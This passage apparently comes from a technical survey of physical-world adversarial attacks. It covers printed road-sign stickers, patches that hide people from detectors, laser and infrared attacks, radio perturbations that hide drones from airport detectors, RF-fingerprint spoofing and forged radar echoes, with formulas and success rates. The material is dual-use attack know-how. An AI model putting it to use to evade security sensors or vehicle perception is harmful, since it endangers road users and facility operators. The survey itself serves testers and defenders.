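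Athalye and colleagues handled printing errors the same way as changes of view. Their 3D printer's colours varied from print to print, so their simulation scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and the overall brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2. For 1,000 flat pictures, the classifier chose the attacker's label in 96.4% of simulated views on average. For 200 textures on simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects.

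The team then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, but they answer Lu and colleagues' question, at least for a classifier.

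A wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation, and if the range is too wide, no solution exists. The method gives no guarantee for views outside the range, so a tester who uses it to check a robot should choose T to match the distances, speeds and lighting in which the robot works.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Many attacks add terms to the loss that steer the pattern towards what a printer can produce. One of them comes from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, who in 2016 fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Their non-printability score compares every colour c in the perturbation, R(δ), with a set P of colours that the printer can reproduce:

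$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{c \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{q \in P} |c - q|$$

If c matches any printable colour, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from all the printable colours adds a large penalty.

The other common term is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels v:

$$\mathrm{TV}(v) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(v_{i,j} - v_{i+1,j})^2 + (v_{i,j} - v_{i,j+1})^2}$$

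This term is higher for a checkerboard than for a set of plain patches, so minimising it pushes the attack towards plain patches, which survive distance and blur.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) combines both terms with a third, the highest objectness score in the picture, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. Minimising the sum produced a printable patch that hides the person holding it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that the patch cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 25.5%, and that the 40-centimetre-square printed patch has to be on the torso. The starting score of exactly 100% suggests that the detector's own output on clean pictures was the reference. If so, the fall measures how much the patch changed that output and leaves out people the detector would have missed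 without the patch.

### Road signs

Athalye and colleagues made small objects of their own. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered full-size road signs with posters and stickers. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also optimises an average over views:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\big[L(\theta, \, x_i + A_i(M \cdot \delta), \, \hat{y})\big]$$

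The mask M is 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background. Aᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in picture xᵢ, and λ sets how strongly the first term limits the size of the perturbation. The picture set Xⱽ includes real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated variations, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone could miss physical effects. They shaped some masks like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

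The signs were tested in two stages. The first used photographs of each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A classifier of 17 common US signs read a stop sign covered by a subtly altered poster as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs. Abstract stickers on a real stop sign also worked in all 15, and stickers shaped like graffiti worked in 10. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%. In the second stage, a phone filmed the sign from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier read the sign with abstract stickers as the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and similar stickers succeeded in 87.5% against a second classifier.

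This answered the objection about movement for a classifier that receives a picture of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped those pictures by hand. When they varied the crop, the attack produced its chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, down from higher rates, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases. They had also built both classifiers, so the results do not show how a commercial traffic-sign system would respond.

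An object detector has to find a sign before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a reply published in October 2017, made this objection to the altered signs. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in software and with some physical objects, though they needed large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

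*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the road-sign method to YOLO v2 and counted the frames in which the detector missed the stop sign. Posters hid the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and two rectangular stickers hid it in 85.0% indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The detector missed the sign in more than half the frames in every condition, so a majority vote over a whole approach would also have missed it. The paper also describes a sticker designed to make the detector report a stop sign that is not there.

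### Stickers, objects, light, lenses and stabilisers

Printing is only one way to change what a camera records, and the alternatives differ mainly in the access they need.

| Means | What the attacker must reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker, poster or worn patch | A surface that the camera will see | People can see it, it cannot adapt once in place, and it needs enough pixels at a distance |
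| Textured object | The object itself, or a chance to replace it | The texture has to work from every side, which takes a larger perturbation |
| Projected, laser or reflected light | A line of sight to the surface | Added light can only brighten, and daylight or a change of angle weakens it |
| Translucent film or extra lens | The camera itself | Only soft shapes are possible, because the film is too close to be in focus |
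| Interference with image stabilisation | The surroundings of the camera's motion sensors | It works only on stabilised cameras and gives coarse control over blur |

Clothing has the difficulties of both a patch and an object, because cloth folds and the wearer moves. *AdvScene* (2026) describes clothing attacks whose simulated views include body pose and cloth deformation.

An attack that uses light leaves no trace once the attacker switches off the light, which need not be visible. *Invisible Mask* (2018) misleads face recognition with infrared light, which some cameras record but people cannot see. Its search found a workable infrared pattern in more than 70% of cases on a large dataset, but this figure does not measure how often the patterns worked on a live camera. An infrared-blocking filter would weaken the attack.

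An attacker can also adjust a light beam as the scene changes. In *Embodied Adversarial Attack*, Sun, Huang and Wei (2023) object that expectation over transformation prepares a single pattern in advance and cannot account for every real condition. In their design, a camera above a road sign watches the approaching car, a small network estimates where the sign appears in the car's view, and a model trained by trial and error adjusts a laser beam on the sign. The attacker needs equipment on site and a surrogate model that resembles the car's. Sun and colleagues collected their data in CARLA, a driving simulator, so they did not test the beam in real daylight.

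An attack on the lens affects every frame wherever the robot goes, so it acts as a universal perturbation made of soft blobs or distortions. The attacker has to touch the camera, though, and could cover it instead, so altering the lens has an advantage only if a blocked camera would raise an alarm.

Attackers can exploit image stabilisation without touching the camera. A stabilised camera measures its own shaking with motion sensors and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. Strong sound or vibration can make those sensors register movement that has not happened, and the compensation then blurs a steady scene. The attacker has to be close or use a powerful source. Because the blur does not add a chosen pattern to the scene, it is easier to make the model miss an object than report a specific one.

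### Features that many models share

Expectation over transformation makes a perturbation robust to the views the attacker simulated. Another approach is to start from features that survive most changes. A classifier relies partly on robust features, such as the overall shape of an animal. These are still informative when the picture is noisy, and other classifiers use them too. It also relies on non-robust features, often fine textures, which predict the label well but vanish under small changes and differ from network to network. An attack that manipulates non-robust features can succeed easily in software but fail when a printer erases them or when the target is another model that never used them.

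*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou et al., AAAI 2025) uses a picture of a black swan as an example. Adding noise moved one network's attention from the feathers to the neck, head and beak. When the team photographed the printed picture from several distances and angles, the attention maps largely matched those for the noisy version, and two other networks focused on the same regions.

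Their Robust Feature Coverage Attack builds on this in two stages. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a list of features and rebuild it. In the first stage, the attacker encodes pictures of the target class and adjusts the features until three surrogate classifiers all recognise the rebuilt picture despite added noise. Features that only one classifier uses, or that noise erases, tend to drop out. In the second stage, the attack uses gradients to find the parts of the victim picture that the classifiers rely on, weakens them and lays the target features over them. A mask then removes unnecessary changes, and further loss terms keep the result smooth and close to the original.

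Wang and colleagues tested this attack and four earlier ones in software on 1,000 pictures. They printed 100 of the resulting images on 10-centimetre squares and photographed them with a phone from 10 centimetres away. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the randomly chosen target label. The table shows their average results for the three surrogate models and for nine models that the attacks had not used.

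| Attack | Surrogates, software | Surrogates, printed | Unseen models, software | Unseen models, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/Paste (patch) | 78% | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| TPA (patch) | 92% | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| RFLA (reflected light) | 87% | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| CleanSheet (perturbed picture) | 94% | 46% | 40% | 19% |
| Robust Feature Coverage Attack | 99% | 83% | 56% | 44% |

On the three surrogate models, the earlier attacks kept about half of their success after printing, while Robust Feature Coverage Attack kept 84%. Printing reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74% to 58%, which is 78% of the original accuracy. This attack's perturbation therefore faded about as much as ordinary picture content, as expected if it consisted of the features that classifiers normally use. The comparison cannot prove that shared features were the cause, because the attacks also differ in how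 and where they change the picture.

The printed attack transferred poorly to a vision transformer, whose architecture differs most from the surrogates, succeeding 14% of the time. At an angle of 45 degrees, its average success rate on unseen models fell to 22%. The reflected-light attack fell to 3% at that angle, but the team's procedure was to print the attacked pictures, so that figure seems to apply to a printed image of the light, not light falling on an object.

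The distances were also short. The longest, 20 centimetres, was only twice the width of the print, which is like viewing a 76-centimetre stop sign from 1.5 metres. Eykholt and colleagues photographed their signs from up to 16 sign-widths away. Dividing distance by printed width lets testers compare experiments of different sizes, although the camera's resolution and field of view also matter.

Wang and colleagues also tested 100 of their images on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. The target class appeared in 36% of MiniGPT-4's answers and 32% of LLaVA's. Adding the target's name or a related term to the question raised these rates to 57% and 50%, though some of the increase may come from the hint itself.

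Two papers from 2026 also combine physical and model transfer in attacks on object detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, volunteers wore printed patches 24 centimetres square, little more than a third of the area of the 2019 person patch. The detector found the volunteers without the patches but missed them with the patches on, even under ordinary changes of pose and viewpoint. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports high success in two physical tests, the first photographing printed pictures that contain the patch and the second placing printed patches in real scenes. A failure in the first test points to printing or the camera, while a failure only in the second points to the scene.

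Attackers who can only query a detector may also need more queries than they could make with printed patches. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists a 2023 patch that needed up to 110,000 queries and had no physical test. For detectors that look down from the air, patch area is the main constraint, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' field test. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a design that places the patch in the background around a vehicle and balances its effect against its size.

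## Radio attacks on classifiers of transmitted signals

Unlike a printed patch, which stays where the attacker puts it, a radio perturbation has to reach the victim's antenna together with the signal it should disguise, and the two usually come from different transmitters along different paths. The success of a radio attack therefore depends mainly on whether a perturbation designed in software still works over the air. Some experiments also test whether attacks work against other models, on other days and with other devices.

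### What reaches the receiver

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, write the received signal as

$$r = H_t\,x + H_a\,\delta + n$$

Here x is the list of I/Q samples the legitimate transmitter sends, δ is the perturbation the attacker sends, and n is noise. H_t and H_a describe the two channels, where a channel is everything that happens to a wave between the transmitting and receiving antennas. In this model, a channel multiplies each sample by a complex number, which scales the amplitude and shifts the phase. For example, a channel that halves the amplitude and shifts the phase by a quarter turn changes the I/Q pair (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.4, 0.3).

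Early software tests left out the attacker's channel, H_a, so the perturbation always arrived as the attacker had computed it. If the attacker sends the small change that raises the classifier's loss fastest and the channel rotates it by an angle φ, the loss rises by cos φ times the planned amount. The effect is halved at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees the perturbation pushes the classifier towards the right answer. Averaged over all angles, the effect is zero. At 2.4 gigahertz, a band that many drones use, the wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so on a direct path the perturbation arrives reversed if the attacker is 6 centimetres further away than planned.

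If a device's owner adds the perturbation δ to their own signal x, both travel through the same channel H_t, and the receiver gets H_t(x + δ) + n, where n is noise.

### Timing, phase and the channel

The attacker usually has to transmit before knowing what the legitimate device will send, so the perturbation cannot depend on the signal. Attacks therefore commonly use one universal perturbation for all signals. Kim and colleagues compute one by recording signals, finding a separate perturbation for each, and keeping the direction that these perturbations have most in common (their first principal component).

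The attacker and the victim also have no shared clock, so the perturbation starts at an unpredictable moment relative to the signal. Gazit and colleagues optimise a short waveform that the attacker plays in a continuous loop. They start the loop at a random point in every training step, so the waveform has to work whichever part of it overlaps the signal. Liu and colleagues also repeat their perturbation, but they model the remaining misalignment as a phase shift. Wi-Fi divides its data among many frequencies called subcarriers, and a delay of Δt rotates the phase of the subcarrier at frequency f by 2πfΔt. Over a band 20 megahertz wide, a delay of only 50 nanoseconds rotates the phase at one edge by a full circle relative to the other.

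Frequency offset arises because no two oscillators run at exactly the same rate. If the attacker's carrier differs from the legitimate one by 1,000 hertz, the angle between the two signals makes a full turn every millisecond. Liu and colleagues treat this as a random rotation of the whole perturbation and optimise its average effect over many angles. To work at every angle, a perturbation has to exploit the network's non-linearity. If the model's output were a single weighted sum, rotating the perturbation by half a turn would reverse its effect on the score.

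An attacker who knows H_a can correct for it. Dividing each sample of the perturbation by its channel coefficient makes the perturbation arrive in the intended shape, but uses most of the power on the samples that the channel weakens most. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, multiplying each sample by the complex conjugate of its coefficient worked better. This also undoes the phase rotation, and it puts the power where the channel is strong. The chain rule leads to the same multiplication, because the gradient with respect to the transmitted perturbation is the gradient at the receiver multiplied by that conjugate.

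Learning H_a is harder, since only the victim's receiver can measure it directly. Liu and colleagues rely on reciprocity, the principle that the channel between two radios is the same in both directions. Their attacker listens to the base station's routine transmissions, estimates the channel from the base station, and uses that estimate for the return path. This method fails against a receiver that never transmits, such as a passive drone detector. Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only what channels are typical. This attacker draws many random channels, computes a perturbation for each, and again keeps the direction common to the perturbations.

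Spectrograms add another obstacle, because many changes to the image don't correspond to any waveform that an attacker could usefully send. To darken a pixel, the attacker would have to cancel the legitimate signal at that time and frequency with a signal of equal amplitude and opposite phase. Gazit and colleagues avoid converting an image back into a waveform by optimising the I/Q samples directly. They make every step from the samples to the detector's input differentiable, so the gradient runs from the detector's output back through the spectrogram to the waveform.

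*Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that FGSM, PGD and ordinary universal perturbations put energy outside the signal's frequency band, which makes them easier to notice on a spectrum display and adds glitches to the signal. The paper's method therefore minimises the share of the perturbation's energy outside the band while still making the classifier mislabel the signal. It also uses a library of perturbations prepared in advance and grouped by modulation type. Because a transmitter knows its own modulation, it can pick a suitable perturbation and add it in real time.

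### Modulation classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack on a modulation classifier assumed that none of these obstacles existed. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, call it an "oracle" scheme because it computes the perturbation from the exact sequence that the classifier receives, including random noise that no transmitter can know in advance. They use the scheme only as a baseline for more realistic attacks.

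Their own work concerns a transmitter that wants to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. It changes its symbols before sending them and rescales the result:

$$x' = \alpha\,(x + \delta)$$

The factor α keeps the total power at its normal level, so any power given to δ reduces the power left for the message. The intended receiver has no information about the perturbation, which therefore acts as extra noise. The simplest version of the attack runs PGD on the symbols and ignores both the noise and the receiver's bit errors. Another version adds the bit error rate to the objective, to trade off causing errors at the eavesdropper against limiting them at the receiver.

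In simulation, Hameed and colleagues found that the transmitter could lower its data rate to reduce the receiver's errors without making the modulation easier to identify. They also found that the eavesdropper could identify the modulation much better by training on signals with many noise levels, in a planned order. An attack that works against one classifier may therefore fail against the same architecture trained on more varied data.

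Kim and colleagues then tested what happens when the perturbation comes from a separate transmitter. They attacked the same classifier design that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked, again in software, but simulated a channel with fading and loss over distance between the attacker and the receiver. At low perturbation power, the 2018 attack had little effect. Attacks that accounted for the channel were effective.

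In the same comparison, knowing the channel helped attackers more than knowing the signal. Given the exact channel, a universal perturbation built from 40 recorded signals did better than other attacks with limited information. At high power, it also beat the method that divides by the channel, which used both the exact channel and the exact input.

Kim and colleagues also describe a black-box attack, which performed about as well as the white-box universal attack when the attacker's knowledge of the channel was limited to its distribution in both cases. The surrogate model had the same architecture as the victim and differed only in its training, so the attack is closer to grey-box by NIST's definitions. The result gives little evidence about whether the attack would transfer to a different kind of network.

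### RAFA: an attack on real radio hardware

In 2023 Liu and colleagues built RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack), which they describe as the first hardware platform for adversarial attacks on learned wireless systems. It transmits from a single antenna.

RAFA attacks two neural networks that depend on transmitted signals, though neither is strictly a classifier. FIRE helps a base station aim its antennas at a client. It measures the channel from the client on one frequency and predicts the channel back to the client on another. DLoc locates a device from the channels that four routers measure. In both systems, the client first sends a preamble, a fixed sequence that the receiver already knows and uses to measure the channel. RAFA adds its perturbation during the preamble, so the receiver measures a slightly wrong channel and passes it to the network.

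Liu and colleagues compute the perturbation with a radio version of expectation over transformation, the method that makes printed patterns robust to different camera views. At each step, they draw random phase rotations, delays and noise, apply them and the estimated H_a to the perturbation, and average the loss over a batch of recorded channels. They then adjust the perturbation to raise that average.

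The researchers tested the RAFA attack on FIRE over the air in a laboratory, with the client at 16 positions. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted channel, which falls as the prediction gets worse. RAFA reduced this ratio by 4.1 decibels on average, from 17.8 decibels, using less than 5% of the signal's power. Random noise under the same power limit reduced it by 2.1 decibels according to the paper's introduction, or about 1.9 according to the detailed results. A universal perturbation optimised without accounting for the radio effects reduced it no more than the noise did. RAFA also cut the client's data rate by 27%.

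Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on DLoc using its developers' recordings, because they lacked the robot that the developers had used to collect location data. RAFA raised the median location error by 71 centimetres, from 1.04 metres. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 2 centimetres for random noise, but its detailed results list 2 centimetres for the ordinary universal perturbation and 8 for noise. Both are far smaller than RAFA's effect. RAFA needed more power against DLoc than against FIRE because it used one antenna against sixteen, so the team raised the cap on the perturbation's largest element from 20% to 50% of the signal's average amplitude.

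The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. Leaving out the attacker's channel reduced the attack's effect on FIRE by 59.5%, while leaving out the random phases and delays reduced it by only 7.5%. Against DLoc, leaving out the phases and delays reduced the effect by 73.4%. FIRE's preprocessing corrects for clock offsets, which also removes some of the attacker's misalignment. DLoc combines signals from four routers, where misalignment matters more. A tester therefore cannot assume that an effect that was unimportant for one system can be left out when simulating another.

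Lack of access to the input also weakened RAFA. In a simulated test on FIRE, an attack with access to each input reduced channel quality by 11.0 decibels, while RAFA reduced it by 7.8 decibels under the same limit.

Using RAFA against a moving robot would be difficult. RAFA took 13 seconds on average to compute a perturbation for FIRE, and each perturbation suits only one value of H_a. The attacker and the base station stayed still during the test. The team used the 5 gigahertz band, where the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so a robot moving at walking pace would carry its receiver out of the conditions that the perturbation suits within a fraction of a second.

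### Hiding one drone from a detector

In a December 2025 study, Gazit and colleagues attack a system closer to those that protect airports. The system's detectors use networks designed for photographs to find drone signals in spectrograms. The team claims to have made the first physical attack on such detectors. They recorded signals from four drones and tested five detectors, Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO.

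The attack's loss function has two parts. One lowers the detector's confidence in every box that overlaps the target drone's real signal by at least half. The other penalises any change in the scores for the remaining drones, which may keep the attack from arousing suspicion, since a detector that suddenly missed every drone would look broken. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was 10 decibels.

The table shows average precision for the target drone in software, so a lower score means a more successful attack. The team trained the surrogates and the victims on separate recordings.

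| Drone and attack | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavic 2 Zoom, no attack | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mavic 2 Zoom, random noise | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Mavic 2 Zoom, white-box | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Mavic 2 Zoom, one surrogate with the victim's architecture | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Mavic 2 Zoom, surrogates of all five architectures | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
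| Mavic 2 Zoom, surrogates of the other four architectures | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Matrice 600, surrogates of all five | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Mavic Air, surrogates of all five | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Mavic Pro, surrogates of all five | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

With white-box access, the attack almost eliminated detection of the Mavic 2 Zoom, reducing average precision across the five detectors to 0.03. Without the victim's parameters, it lost about half its effect, even when the attacker knew the architecture. Average precision was 0.49 with one surrogate of the right architecture and 0.52 with four surrogates of other architectures, so knowing the architecture gave little advantage over combining several different surrogates. Using all five surrogates together worked better than either, lowering average precision to 0.35.

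The results for the other drones vary much more. One perturbation for the Matrice 600 reduced YOLOv11's average precision to 0.03 but left YOLOv8's at 0.80. Two detectors still scored at least 0.90 on the Mavic Pro, so the attack probably had little effect on them, but the study gives no separate baseline for that drone. An attacker using this method could not have known in advance which detectors it would fool, although Gazit and colleagues describe the patterns as consistent across drones.

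The team tested the perturbation from all five surrogates over the air, with the Mavic 2 Zoom as the target. A separate transmitter broadcast the perturbation while all four drones were operating, and the team measured how often each detector missed the target's signals at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Each cell gives the missed-detection rate without the attack, then with it.

| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
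|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 1.7% → 100% | 1.0% → 100% | 0.7% → 71.5% | 0.4% → 100% | 3.9% → 90.3% |
| 5 metres | 0.9% → 100% | 0.2% → 100% | 5.2% → 100% | 1.7% → 100% | 2.9% → 90.7% |
| 7 metres | 3.0% → 100% | 1.3% → 99.5% | 9.6% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% | 7.6% → 87.5% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations, the detector missed at least 99% of the target's signals. The detectors still found most signals from the other drones. The highest missed-detection rate for the other drones' signals was 18.3%, for YOLOv11 at 7 metres, compared with 12.3% without the attack.

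These figures are not directly comparable with the software results for the same perturbation, which look weaker, with average precision between 0.23 and 0.54. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. It would stay the same if the attack lowered the confidence of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.3 and every false box stayed below 0.3, but a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would then miss everything. Since the team reports only average precision in software and only missed detections over the air, their results cannot show how much of the attack's strength survived transmission.

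The over-the-air test is also not evidence of transfer to an unknown detector, because the team optimised the perturbation on surrogates of every architecture they tested. The target detectors differed from the surrogates only in their training data and the resulting parameters. In software, the perturbation optimised on all five architectures was the strongest attack short of white-box access. The team did not transmit the weaker perturbation optimised on only the four architectures other than the target's.

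The physical conditions also favoured the attacker. The drones sat idle in an office at fixed distances, and the target stayed on one radio channel. A flying drone's traffic differs from an idle one's, and its link may hop between frequencies, so a perturbation for one channel would not always overlap with the signal. The effect of longer distances is unclear because the tests only went up to 7 metres. If the drone carried the second transmitter, the signal and the perturbation would weaken together, and their ratio might hold over a long range.

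### Device fingerprints

Classifiers that identify individual transmitters are vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations on networks that recognise ten LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for equipment such as sensors. They tested a convolutional network, which scans the signal's spectrogram for local patterns, and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), which process it as a sequence. They recorded the devices in an office from two metres away.

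The team added the perturbations directly to the spectrogram at the classifier's input and did not transmit them. Their results are therefore a worst case, and some perturbations may not correspond to any real waveform.

With white-box access and a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 30 decibels, PGD reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. At 54 decibels, where the perturbation has about a 250,000th of the signal's power, PGD still caused 96.2% of packets to be mislabeled, and FGSM 87.2%. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Such weak perturbations may be enough because fingerprints are themselves tiny deviations in a signal.

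Universal perturbations needed more power than FGSM and PGD. At 40 decibels, FGSM and PGD fooled the recurrent networks almost every time, while universal perturbations succeeded about 80% of the time against LSTM and 60% against GRU. Their success levelled off at 90% however strong they were, which in this test means the classifier failed completely. A strong universal perturbation makes the classifier give every packet the same label, and with ten devices that label is still correct for a tenth of the packets.

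Ma and colleagues then found that a perturbation computed from recordings made in August still fooled the convolutional network about 84% of the time on recordings from late December and early January. Perturbations computed from one group of devices also worked almost as well on a classifier for another group. Perturbations transferred less well between convolutional and recurrent networks.

They also simulated an attacker who waits for a packet before transmitting. Each packet begins with eight identical chirps, each lasting about a millisecond at the team's settings. The attacker recognises the packet from the first two chirps and starts transmitting up to a millisecond later, so the perturbation covers only five to six of the eight. This attack worked better than transmitting continuously without alignment, and at higher power it approached the effect of a perfectly aligned perturbation.

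Finally, the team combined a different network, different devices and the late start. At 18 decibels, the convolutional network mislabelled 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), 81.3 percentage points more than with random noise. This is a demanding test of transfer to other models and devices, but it does not show whether the attack works over the air, because the team simulated the delay without a radio channel between the attacker and the receiver.

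A transmitter may also want to hide its fingerprint from an eavesdropper. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) consider a transmitter that perturbs its signal and an intended receiver that knows how to filter out the perturbation. They doubt that this protects the transmitter for long, and report that on real Wi-Fi recordings, an eavesdropper using a time-frequency classifier performed about as well as the intended receiver.

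Yuan and Sahay also assume that attackers cannot copy a fingerprint, because reproducing another device's hardware defects is too hard. *Replicating the Signature*, the 2026 impersonation study, challenges that assumption with 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model and separate receivers for the attacker and the victim. Each receiver adds its own imperfections to the signal, so a surrogate trained on the attacker's recordings partly learns those of the attacker's receiver, which are absent from the signals the victim's classifier processes.

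The study considers attackers with full access (the victim's receiver and classifier), limited access (only the receiver) and no access to either. A small PGD perturbation did little better than random guessing at every level. A larger one made the classifier identify the signal as coming from the attacker's chosen device 63% of the time, but only with full access. It also corrupted 14.6% of the message bits, so the victim might accept the device but be unable to read its message.

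The study's own method uses a neural network to estimate eight imperfections in the target's recorded signal, such as its frequency offset. A signal generator then applies them to any message the attacker chooses. The estimator needs no examples with known imperfections because it learns by rebuilding each recorded signal from the message bits and its own estimates, then reducing the difference between the rebuilt and recorded signals. The method counts as spoofing by the definition used earlier, although one version also refines the forged signal with a small PGD step computed on a surrogate.

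When the team fed the forged signals directly into classifiers that distinguish 12 devices, the victim identified more than 97% of them as the chosen target at all three levels of access. With 31 devices and no access, the rate fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, still far above the 3% expected from guessing. In a larger set, more devices have similar imperfections, which makes it harder to imitate exactly one.

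The attack's success rate fell as the signal weakened, from a signal-to-noise ratio of about 38 decibels over a cable to between 9 and 13 decibels over the air at 7 metres. The attacker's transmitter also leaves its own fingerprint on the forged signal. The transmitter, the channel and the victim's receiver together added a frequency offset of about 870 hertz. Measuring these distortions and correcting for them beforehand raised the success rate by up to 20%. However, an attacker without access to the victim's receiver cannot directly measure its part of the offset, so the corrected results seem to assume slightly more access than the study's strictest attacker has.

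## Attacks on radar and radio sensing

A radar transmits its own signal and measures the echoes, so an attacker can fake an echo without knowing anything about the software that interprets it. The best-demonstrated radar attacks therefore do not need to transfer between models. They only have to work in the physical world, where timing errors of a few billionths of a second matter. Attacks on the learned models that interpret radar data must also transfer between models, and the gesture and gait studies described below tested this kind of transfer on radar data altered in software.

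### How a radar measures distance and speed

The difference frequency f between the outgoing chirp and its echo is 2dS/c, where d is the distance, S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light. Solving for distance gives

$$d = \frac{c\,f}{2S}$$

Suppose the chirp rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond and the difference frequency is 2 megahertz. The outgoing frequency takes about 67 nanoseconds to rise by 2 megahertz, so the wave spent 67 nanoseconds travelling. It covered 20 metres there and back in that time, so the object is 10 metres away.

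If an attacker at that distance replies with a copy of the chirp delayed by a further 100 nanoseconds, the outgoing frequency rises by another 3 megahertz in that time. The difference frequency becomes 5 megahertz, and the radar reports an object at 25 metres, 15 metres farther away than the attacker. A delay t adds ct/2 to the reported distance at any sweep rate, where c is the speed of light.

The forged echo must also arrive at nearly the right time for the radar to register it. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) note in *MadRadar* that modern automotive radars filter out difference frequencies above 10 to 20 megahertz. With a limit of 15 megahertz and the sweep rate above, the radar filters out anything that arrives more than half a microsecond after the outgoing chirp, which corresponds to a range of 75 metres.

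For speed, the radar compares the phase of the echo from one chirp to the next. If the phase changes by φ over a chirp period T, the speed towards or away from the radar is

$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\varphi}{4\pi T}$$

where λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres at 77 gigahertz. An object moving at 10 metres per second covers 0.2 millimetres in a 20-microsecond chirp period. The round trip changes by 0.4 millimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength, so the phase shifts by about 37 degrees. Above roughly 49 metres per second, the phase changes by more than half a turn per chirp and the radar reports the wrong speed, because it cannot count whole turns.

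A radar makes both measurements over a few hundred chirps, which together form a frame. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid in which each cell holds the energy returned at one combination of distance and speed. Software marks a cell as a detection if its energy exceeds a threshold, usually set from the energy in the surrounding cells. It then groups neighbouring detections into objects.

### Forged echoes, passive objects and perturbations

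Papers on "radar attacks" cover spoofing with forged echoes, adversarial perturbations, and passive objects, such as pieces of metal or absorbing material, that change what the scene reflects.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Would a perfect recogniser resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged echo | The radar's waveform, including its sweep rate and chirp timing | No, because the measurement itself is false |
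| Passive object | The frequency band and likely viewing direction, plus the radar's settings if the object is tuned to them | Sometimes, depending on whether the true echo is still legible |
| Adversarial perturbation | The victim model or a good surrogate, and the waveform too if the attack is over the air | Yes |

*Who is in Control?* (2020) studies radar spoofing against self-driving cars. The attacker knows the radar's waveform settings but does not need to know the car's perception algorithm. An attacker using RAFA against localisation, however, needs gradients from the network that estimates the location.

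Only the perturbation is always an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the error comes from the model. A passive object also qualifies if the attacker chooses its shape or position to exploit a particular model, as a printed patch does for a camera. The distinction matters to a tester because retraining the model might stop a perturbation but cannot recover the true distance when the radar has measured it wrongly.

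### Sending the radar's own signal back

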